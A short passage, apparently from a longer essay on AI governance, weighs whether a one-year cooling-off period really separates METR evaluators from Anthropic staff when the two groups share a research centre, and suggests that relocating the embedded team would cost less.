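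A cooling-off period separates evaluators from developers' staff less than the formula implies if the two groups still meet. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also said that it worked from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An evaluator could therefore keep seeing Anthropic staff during her year away from evaluating the company. If the two groups still share a building, moving METR's embedded team elsewhere would be a cheaper way to reduce contact than a one-year wait, which requires 26 more people when terms last a year.
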